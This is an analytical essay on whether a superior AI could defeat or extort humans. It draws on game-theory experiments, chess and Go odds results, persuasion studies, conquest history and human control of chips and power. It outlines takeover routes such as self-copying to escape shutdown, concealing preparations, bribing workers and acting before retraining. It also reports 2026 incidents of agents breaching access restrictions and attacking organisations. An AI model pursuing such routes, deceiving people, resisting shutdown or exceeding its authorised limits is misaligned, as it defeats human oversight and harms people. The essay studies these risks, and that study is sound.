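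The other kind of partner has a theory of mind, which here means recognising that the extortioner has a strategy and could change it. This partner can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. The repeated game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both worse off. With a factor of 3, the extortioner loses three times as much from a refusal as the partner does. But refusing can lower the demand only if the extortioner is paying attention. If the extortioner has fixed the strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the partner gains nothing by refusing.

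Perfect prediction would tell an AI how much extortion a particular person would tolerate. If someone would refuse any extortion factor above 2, the AI would do best to choose 2, taking 3.50 and leaving the person 2.25. Without this knowledge, it might choose 3 and receive only 1, or settle for an equal split. Prediction therefore lets the AI push each person to their limit, but that limit still depends on what the person is willing to refuse.

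### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested extortion on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, earning €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 or nothing per round. The researchers didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning they also rewarded cooperation but were designed never to earn more than their partner.

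The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs. The stronger extortioner averaged €0.192 a round, compared with €0.237 for the more generous of the other two programs. The extortioner's average was about half of the €0.373 it could expect in a long game against someone who always cooperated.

Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less lost €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029.

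The students might not have understood what the extortioners were doing, since the unfairness emerges only over many rounds. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. This reciprocity held down the extortioners' earnings whether or not a student recognised the strategy. Most participants also reported that equality had influenced their decisions. An AI that foresaw these responses and cared only about its own earnings would have chosen strong generosity over strong extortion and earned 23% more.

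Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the result depended on the short game and on what the students believed about their opponent. They recruited 256 students, who played either 60 or 500 rounds against the strongly extortionate or strongly generous strategy from the German experiment. The researchers told half the students that they would face a fixed computer program, and told the rest only that they would face a fixed opponent. These were the more profitable strategies in each condition:

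| What the students knew | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent was a computer program | No significant difference | Extortion |
| The opponent was "fixed" | Generosity | Generosity |

In the long games where students knew they were playing a program, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263. Students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.127 points, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. But when students didn't know their opponent was a program, their cooperation with the extortionate program fell over the 500 rounds.

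These results suggest that people may give in more readily to a machine than to an opponent they think could be human. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because people expect less fairness from machines. Another possible explanation is that refusing a fixed computer program is pointless because it can't be persuaded to offer more, whereas a "fixed opponent" could just mean the same opponent in every round. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human with a fixed strategy. People might resist an AI that could change its demands, even if they knew it was a machine.

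Some students never became more cooperative, even over 500 rounds, and the extortioner's average stayed well below its maximum of 3.73. But students in both experiments played for small sums, so the results don't show how people would behave if refusal put their livelihoods or lives at risk.

Refusal may also fail to discipline an opponent that wants to be ahead. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had people play each other for 49 rounds. In some games, one or both players could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Players who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. They earned less from the game itself than generous players did in games without a bonus, but the bonus more than made up for the difference. An AI that wanted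 control over people, and not just the benefits of working with them, might be similarly hard to discipline.

### How a more capable AI might respond

An AI could try to change the game. A comment on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post about contests between players who can predict each other, sums up the paradox of omniscience as "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses". The commenter infers that God would refuse to play, or would change the game or its payoffs, and adds that anyone very good at prediction has the same problem. An AI might change the payoffs by copying itself to places people can't reach, so that a shutdown would no longer hurt it much.

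People who can change the game seem to exploit that power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) includes a treatment in which some players had a stronger position because partners could be replaced. Of the 29 players in that position, 13 behaved like extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for the others, while their partners earned 16.1. A partner's refusal is less of a threat if someone else can take that partner's place.

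Extortion tends to fail in games that don't suit it. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. Elsewhere, cooperation broke down. Prediction could help an AI work out which changes to the game would favour it, but making them would take access, resources or other people's help. People can change the game too, and Wang and colleagues point out that an option to leave would protect them from extortion.

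An AI could also hide that a game is going on. If it only has to keep its foresight secret, this may take little beyond prediction, since people who don't know about the foresight can't use it to their advantage. A bid for power would usually also take deception or control over information, because the AI would have to conceal its preparations from everyone who might respond. People could also commit to a firm response without being sure that an AI can predict them, and the German students show that reciprocity gives some protection even when nobody has explained the extortion.

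Even if an AI can predict when people will be unready to form a threat, it still needs the speed and means to finish acting before they recover.

In Chicken, an AI could reverse the paradox by committing first. If the person knew that the AI would go straight whatever happened, the person would do best to swerve. But the person has to learn of the commitment and believe it, and the AI has to keep to it even if it foresees a collision. Ignoring its own forecasts in this way requires control over its future behaviour, not predictive ability.

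DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. For example, developers or the AIs themselves might use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, to let others verify a commitment. The paper models two AIs bargaining with each other and assumes that every commitment is fully credible. An AI might find it harder to convince people who couldn't check the interpretability evidence themselves.

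Commitments can also be conditional. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if the two sides can't agree. An AI that predicted people perfectly and followed this policy would take everything from those who would give in, but those who would rather fight than accept less than half could still keep half.

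DiGiovanni also describes an AI that temporarily stops itself from learning what the other side has committed to. If the other side knows this, it has less reason to commit to a high demand, because the demand can't influence the AI. A perfect predictor would have to give up its foresight for a while to do this. The tactic is risky because the other side might do the same. If both have committed to going straight by the time they can learn of each other's commitments again, neither can avoid the collision.

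## How much superior skill achieves against a stronger starting position

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can know a superhuman AI would defeat them without knowing how. They compare it to a top chess program. Nobody can predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but it is easy to predict who will win.

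Chess ratings put a number on this confidence. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to TechSpot, the chess engine Stockfish is rated about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player ever. With an 800-point gap, Stockfish would score about 99% of the possible points in games against him. Engine ratings come mainly from games against other engines, so the comparison with people is rough.

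Combining many experts might not help much. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum imagines all the world's chess grandmasters jointly choosing one move a day against AlphaZero. Nobody has run this contest, but the contributor would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one.

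If the same reasoning applied to a struggle for control of the world, people's resistance could be negligible even though nobody could say how the AI would overcome it. A reviewer for Lawfare thinks the book doesn't prove this, or its claims about how hard it is to align an AI and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Such a struggle would also differ from a normal game of chess, where both players start with the same pieces and neither can change the rules or switch the other off. People would start with most of the world's weapons, factories and power stations. They also make many of the rules, and they might be able to switch the AI off.

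### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long evened out differences in skill by giving odds, where the stronger player starts without some pieces. Beginners learn to value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an amateur's attempt to find out how large a handicap the chess engine Stockfish needed before they could beat it. The amateur's estimated rating was about 1100, which implies a one in 1.3 million chance of winning a normal game. They won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, they lost about 20 games before drawing one, and played about 30 more before winning.

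The amateur swapped pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, they started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, the lead became 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. The amateur concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome.

Several readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves assuming the other player will reply as well as it would, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Developers have since trained a version of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, specifically to play without a queen, using a model of strong human players as its opponent. In March 2025 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds bots, estimated that a person needed a blitz (very fast chess) rating of about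 2550 on the website Lichess to break even with it. The amateur's Lichess blitz rating was 1200. Extra thinking time may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The odds bots win by playing moves that are objectively worse but harder for people to answer. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that Leela will retreat a knight to a poor square to avoid a swap, and that it steers towards positions unfamiliar to people. An equally strong opponent would probably punish these moves, because a player who exploits someone else's habits has to become exploitable too. A participant in the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) similarly thinks the approach works very well against people but probably less well against other engines. The bots therefore owe much of their ability to overcome a missing queen to knowledge of the mistakes people make.

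### Records against strong players

An extra knight used to be enough for a grandmaster to beat an engine. David Smerdon won five of six games against the engine Komodo at knight odds in 2020. Results have changed since developers began training engines for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a one-sided match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results at rook odds. The table lists these and two other matches.

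| Missing piece | Human opponents | Time for each player | Engine's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024, before the specialised training | 3 to 5 minutes, plus a few seconds a move | 2, 2, 6 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 3 to 10 minutes, plus a few seconds a move | 6, 7, 1 |
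| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, from February 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

In the Jerusalem event, people played at a slow, classical pace for prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on Kaufman's home computer. Even so, nobody won at rook odds with accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with accuracy of 90% to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made one serious mistake, then usually won as the opponent made a series of smaller ones.

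More thinking time helps people a great deal. Kaufman estimated from these results that people at rook odds play about 600 rating points better in classical chess than in blitz. He thinks a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds in classical chess, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a report that grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela four to three with one game left.

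In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave players an extra second a move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at this slower pace before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. No other grandmaster who tried came close to an even score. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, although it had started in a position that most players would resign.

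Participants found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela usually repeated moves when it was still far behind. This matters for the comparison with an AI that might seize power, because people would only have to keep what they already had, which is closer to a draw than a win.

These records can also stand in for the chance of success in the earlier calculation, which began with an AI that would seize power only if that chance was above 67%. Leela won 58% of its classical games at rook odds. A player with the AI's payoffs would choose not to play at that win rate, even against much less skilled opponents, but would play at 78%, Leela's win rate against Lenderman. A much more skilled AI can therefore have good reason not to seize power, but a modest increase in its chance of success may remove that reason.

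Resources also help more when their owner is skilled. As a child, the amateur often lost to their father at queen odds because they kept giving pieces away, but as an adult they beat Stockfish at the same odds. Someone who owned every data centre in a country would gain little from that control in an emergency if they didn't know which machines to switch off. So skill and resources have no fixed exchange rate even in chess, and there is even less reason to expect one elsewhere.

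### Weaknesses in superhuman play

A much weaker player can sometimes win because a stronger one has a blind spot. In 2022 Adam Gleave and other researchers trained a program only to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Its best strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo often failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

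People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers responded by adding positions involving the trick to its training. Researchers also tried a different kind of neural network and repeated training against new attackers. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but by 2024 newly trained attackers had beaten all of them.

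This is good evidence that superhuman average performance doesn't make a system safe from weaker opponents. However, the researchers had advantages that people might not have in a real conflict. This time they could freeze the policy of the stronger player, KataGo, and play against it as often as they liked, whereas an AI that had already gained control would not let people try again.

Practice also helped people against the chess bots. Xiong lost more than he won on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, and he had already played many very fast games against the bot that gives queen odds. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player who had already beaten Leela when it started without one knight describes using an old gambit to beat it when it started without the other. People would do much worse if they had only one game to find such a weakness, unless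 they could test the AI or a close copy beforehand.

A blind spot may also come up too rarely to matter. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out that top chess engines misjudge certain positions, rating a draw as a win for the side with extra pieces. They still beat people almost every time, because people can rarely steer a game into those positions. The essay concludes that an AI could take over the world without being better than people at every task.

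### Persuasion and bargaining

Persuasion is a more open contest than chess because it has no complete list of legal moves, and the other person can change the subject or leave. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

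In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The figures below are points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
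|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates of individual persuaders' persuasiveness exceeded the AI's.

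AI also did better when money was involved. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, while those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave 7 pence more.

Much of this advantage came from speed. The AI averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was. A rule that limits speed can therefore remove an advantage that training people does not, if someone can enforce it.

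Participants were poor at noticing when their partner misinformed them. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to an AI they knew was working against them.

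Most of the change in attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. An AI might keep people persuaded by talking to them repeatedly, but the experiments did not test this.

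The coached debaters achieved about 70% of the AI's effect, whereas Carlsen could expect about 1% of the points against Stockfish. These numbers measure different things, but they suggest how much the form of a contest matters. In chess, the slightly better player wins the whole game. Persuasion usually changes people's views only partly, and here the AI had no opponent arguing the other side to the same person. A small lead could still decide a close election or committee vote, where the outcome is all or nothing.

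Superior skill has a clearer limit in bargaining. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £100 for something and the seller would accept as little as £80. The better negotiator can gain at most £20 by choosing the right offer. To gain more, the negotiator must change what the other side will accept, for example by persuading the seller that the price is about to collapse. People's willingness to refuse set a similar limit in the extortion games.

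### Strategically superhuman AI

An AI can be better than experts at persuasion, mathematics and chess without being able to defeat a government. To judge the danger, some AI safety researchers therefore ask whether an AI agent is strategically superhuman, meaning better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

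This standard is narrower than general intelligence, since an AI could meet it while remaining worse than people at many things, such as composing music or repairing a roof. But the AI must be able to carry out its plans, not only make better ones than people do. A strategist inside a simulation with no connection to the world would have no strategic power. A clever agent on a laptop would also fall short if it lacked the resources to compete with the strongest human groups.

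An AI might also have to become more capable just to stay ahead as people improve, since a ministry with good AI advisers is a stronger opponent than the same ministry without them. But a capable AI might adopt many of the same tools and methods, which would limit the advantage people could gain from them.

The term "strategically superhuman" is useful for describing what to watch for, but it is a poor basis for predicting who would win, because it already means that an AI can outdo the best human groups in its actual circumstances. Leela plays with equal skill with or without a queen, but it wins less often without one. Similarly, evidence that an AI plans better than people doesn't establish that it is strategically superhuman unless we also know what it controls.

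### Small forces that conquered empires

Small groups have sometimes defeated much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. People who worry about AI takeover often use these cases to argue that an AI would not need many resources at first, because it could exploit a larger society's weaknesses.

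Cortés needed far more than 500 soldiers to win, however. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. When Cortés returned to besiege the capital, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Smallpox had also spread through central Mexico and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. The Spaniards had brought the disease unintentionally, so the deaths it caused are not evidence of superior strategy.

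Pizarro also arrived at a good moment. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, which left many people in the empire willing to help Atahualpa's enemies. An epidemic, perhaps of smallpox, had probably killed their father a few years earlier. Capturing the emperor gave Pizarro great influence over a centralized state, but it did not end resistance. The Incas besieged the Spaniards in Cusco in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

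These cases strongly support one part of the argument about AI, which is that a population does not automatically fight as one side, and a newcomer can gain an army by helping some people against others. The capability gap is between an AI and humans acting together, but they might never do so. Companies, governments or political movements might help an AI because they expect to gain from it.

The same history suggests that the more capable party cannot always treat everyone else as part of the environment. Cortés had to bargain with the Tlaxcalans because he depended on them for food, shelter and soldiers, and they could have destroyed his force when it retreated to their territory. An AI that relied on human allies would likewise have to consider how they would respond if it broke its promises, at least until it no longer needed them.

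The conquests are also poor evidence about intelligence. The Spaniards had steel weapons, horses, ocean-going ships and reinforcements, but there is no reason to think they were cleverer than the people they fought. A superhuman AI might invent comparable advantages, though it would need time and equipment to build them. Lists of famous conquests also leave out failed expeditions. Two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors defeated Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's expedition at Champotón, and he died of his wounds.

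### From closed games to the world

In a small enough game, extra skill eventually stops helping. Anyone who knows how to play noughts and crosses can draw with any opponent, even a far more intelligent one. Chess leaves much more room for skill, and the real world offers far more possible actions than chess. One reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* compares humans in the real world to a four-year-old who keeps forgetting the rules in their third game of chess. On this view, the chess results understate what a superhuman AI could do, because having more possible actions means there are more good moves that people have never considered.

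Another reader replies that a larger space also contains more uncertainty. A slight advantage in judgement may add up over thousands of decisions but make little difference in a single contest. Leela's bots had also played more than a million games against people by December 2025, whereas an AI could not practise seizing power in the same way.

Speed would probably matter more outside chess. A chess engine has to wait for its opponent to move, but elsewhere a fast AI could take a thousand actions while a person was deciding on one. The results at different time limits and the persuasion experiments both suggest that people are much less likely to succeed when they have to keep up with a machine. Some actions still depend on slower processes, such as building a factory or moving an army.

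People facing a hostile AI can also change the rules, which chess players cannot do. In the discussion of the chess essay, one reader cites Operation Bernhard, a German plan in the Second World War to forge British banknotes, as evidence that a hostile intelligence could wreck an economy. Another replies that a government could use tax and bank records to restore people's money and then issue notes that are harder to forge. Officials would have to realise what was happening and agree on this response, and an AI that acted quickly or divided them might prevent both.

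The amateur draws a comparison with a rogue AI that people catch early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers and all the world's armies are against it. Even great intelligence would be little help against a missile about to hit the building where the AI runs. But this scenario may understate what the AI could do, since an intelligent player that starts with few resources would probably avoid an open fight. Unlike a chess player, who has to start with the pieces on the board, an AI may be able to wait and improve its position first by cooperating, making allies and acquiring resources lawfully.

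Chess experts also misjudged how large a disadvantage skill could overcome. Kaufman recalls that ten years earlier, people would have treated the idea of an engine giving queen odds to a strong player as a joke. His estimates still imply that a sufficiently strong human can win, particularly with time to think. Likewise, people could need a much larger advantage to protect themselves from a superhuman AI than it seems today, but they might still be able to keep one that large. How much of their advantage remained when the AI acted would depend on how much of the world's machinery they had handed over by then.

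## Human control of chips, electricity and labour

An AI can't run without machines that people build, power and repair. The argument that a large capability gap would leave an AI with no strategic reason to take people into account assumes that they control nothing it needs, which is plainly untrue in 2026. That may soon change, though, and even now an AI might need help from only some people.

### What keeps an AI running

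Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. The chips need constant electricity, almost all of which turns into heat, so each building also needs nearly continuous cooling. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. At full power it would use roughly as much electricity as 800,000 American homes.

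Chips, pumps and transformers eventually fail, and replacing them requires a long chain of industries. The researcher Ajeya Cotra describes this chain in a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. It runs from mines that produce very pure quartz, through factories that make silicon wafers, to the lithography machines that etch circuits onto them. Companies are still adding hardware quickly. According to Fortune, the chip designer Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the three months to late July 2026.

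A data centre that loses its electricity stops once its batteries and backup generators run out, but one that can't get new chips could keep running for years as its old ones slowly failed. Control over electricity is therefore useful in an emergency, while control over chip factories mainly limits how fast a population of AIs can grow.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who do all this work. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, agrees. Lee points out that these people are scattered. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables, and if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

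Much of what people who make chips know isn't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

### When AI could do without people

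Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power stations, factories and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. A brilliant AI would not qualify if people still repaired its power stations and it had too few robots to take over the work.

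She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and she suspects that poor control software is a bigger obstacle than poor bodies. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies also fall short, particularly the hands, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. He once wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company that makes them had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere, even though they had worked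 well from the start.

A rough calculation shows why repair matters. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, and an AI population needs 10 million working robots. If the robots never wear out, there will be enough after ten years. If each one lasts only a week, it will take until the seventeenth year for the factories to make enough to keep 10 million working. Any industry would struggle to double its output every year for ten years, and Lee thinks replacing people could take 100 million robots or even a billion.

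Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do the work of chip-factory technicians because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest of the unwritten knowledge by trial and error. She also thinks very capable AIs might invent quite different technology, such as tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do, and so need fewer robots. Lee's examples come from industries in which people did the engineering, so they are weaker evidence about a world in which far more capable AIs do it. But Cotra's forecast depends on such AIs arriving soon.

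Automation could also stall just before it replaces all human labour. Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a machine that can do everything. An economy could then produce far more per worker and still stop if the workers left.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three milestones. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows a computer down. For the industries that make and run AI, adequacy is roughly the point of self-sufficiency. An AI population that had only just reached it could survive without people but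 would lose most of its output, so it would have a strong reason to keep them working.

### The pauses of 2026

Several AI developers stopped some of their own systems in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its post *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

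OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped a training run after the agent being trained got round a restriction on internet access, and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

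These decisions are good evidence that people could still stop advanced AI systems in 2026 and that companies would sometimes do so even when it hurt their own interests. But the developers controlled the computers, and the systems had no independent supply of chips or power. A company also can't pause copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

Noticing a problem took longer than stopping a training run. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The company may have noticed earlier. A week is quick for an investigation, but it would be too slow if an AI could put itself beyond people's reach in three days. Other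 incidents may have gone undetected.

### Getting people to do the work

An AI that needs human labour doesn't need the support of humanity as a whole. Ten million workers would be about one person in 800, and 1,000 workers would be one in eight million. Cotra argues that the number matters a great deal because, once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people who were willing or under pressure could be enough.

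An AI wouldn't have to persuade most of the workers it needed. A power station technician, paid by an electricity company, already helps to run whatever AI systems the station supplies. To use their control over electricity, people would have to realise something was wrong, agree about it and then interrupt normal work. An AI with money could also hire people through ordinary businesses, and some of them might not know they were working for an AI. Deception might work for a while, since the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing false claims. Keeping thousands of people deceived for years would be harder, especially if they talked to each other.

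Skills also affect how much any group of workers can achieve by refusing to work. An AI could easily replace people who carry boxes, but perhaps not the few who understand a particular lithography machine. Cotra asks whether unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces could do the specialised jobs if an AI directed every step. Lee thinks this might be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he expects it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't tolerate it.

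As Cotra says, AI systems could take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work, just as rulers have always depended on the people they rule. People's protection lies in their ability to refuse work collectively, and an AI could weaken that ability by paying some of them well, as Cortés gained an army by siding with the Aztecs' enemies.

An AI might also wait. If companies are already building robots and automating chip factories for profit, an AI could behave well until it no longer needed people, and its good behaviour would probably encourage them to automate faster. But while it waited, its developers might retrain it, replace it or discover what it wanted. An AI that expected this would have a reason to act before it was ready, and a failed attempt would give people a warning.

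In the meantime, people may come to depend on AI more than it depends on them. As hospitals, banks and armies rely more on AI systems, a government's threat to shut those systems down becomes less believable, because a shutdown would also harm its own country. Keeping some essential services able to run without AI would make a shutdown less harmful and the threat more believable.

### Would an AI trade with people?

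*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) responds to people who expect a powerful AI to take what it wants, and who sometimes remark that humans don't trade with ants. It argues that this comparison is wrong about ants, which could do many useful jobs that humans can't force them to do, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, finding leaks in walls and keeping other insects off crops. Humans can kill the ants, but they gain only some dirt and a few crumbs.

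Ants could be cheap to hire. Grace estimates that a colony of a million could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks the colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Even a deal in which the ants left the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden would benefit both sides.

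Grace thinks humans never trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Ants might also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, who can understand an offer and keep to it, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply.

She concedes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI systems will probably at some point do everything people can do. She doubts that this will happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, and suggests that people might remain useful in a number of niches for a while. They could also offer not to get in the way, which takes no skill, but that is worth something to an AI only if removing them would take some effort.

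Comparative advantage, an idea from economics, is a more general argument that the weaker party can find work. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person the equivalent of five reports in exchange for each repair, both are better off.

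Comparative advantage determines who should do which job to produce the most, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on. The AI won't pay more for a repair than the value of 10 reports. If reports sell for $2 each, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If there are so many AIs that a report sells for a cent, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour, though the comparative advantage is the same. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point by noting that there are fewer horses now than in the past.

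A more optimistic essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, replies that people differ from AIs much more than horses differ from cars, so people can specialise, and that they will own the wealth automation creates. That difference could well preserve some jobs. But ownership can't settle whether an AI would seize power, since an AI that did might not respect property.

Another argument for continued human work is that if chips are scarce, it may not be worth using them on jobs that people can do. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* accepts the basic principle but disputes that it extends to a world in which AIs are better than people at everything. Scarcity protects workers only while it lasts, and an AI economy that could build its own chip factories would tend to end the shortage.

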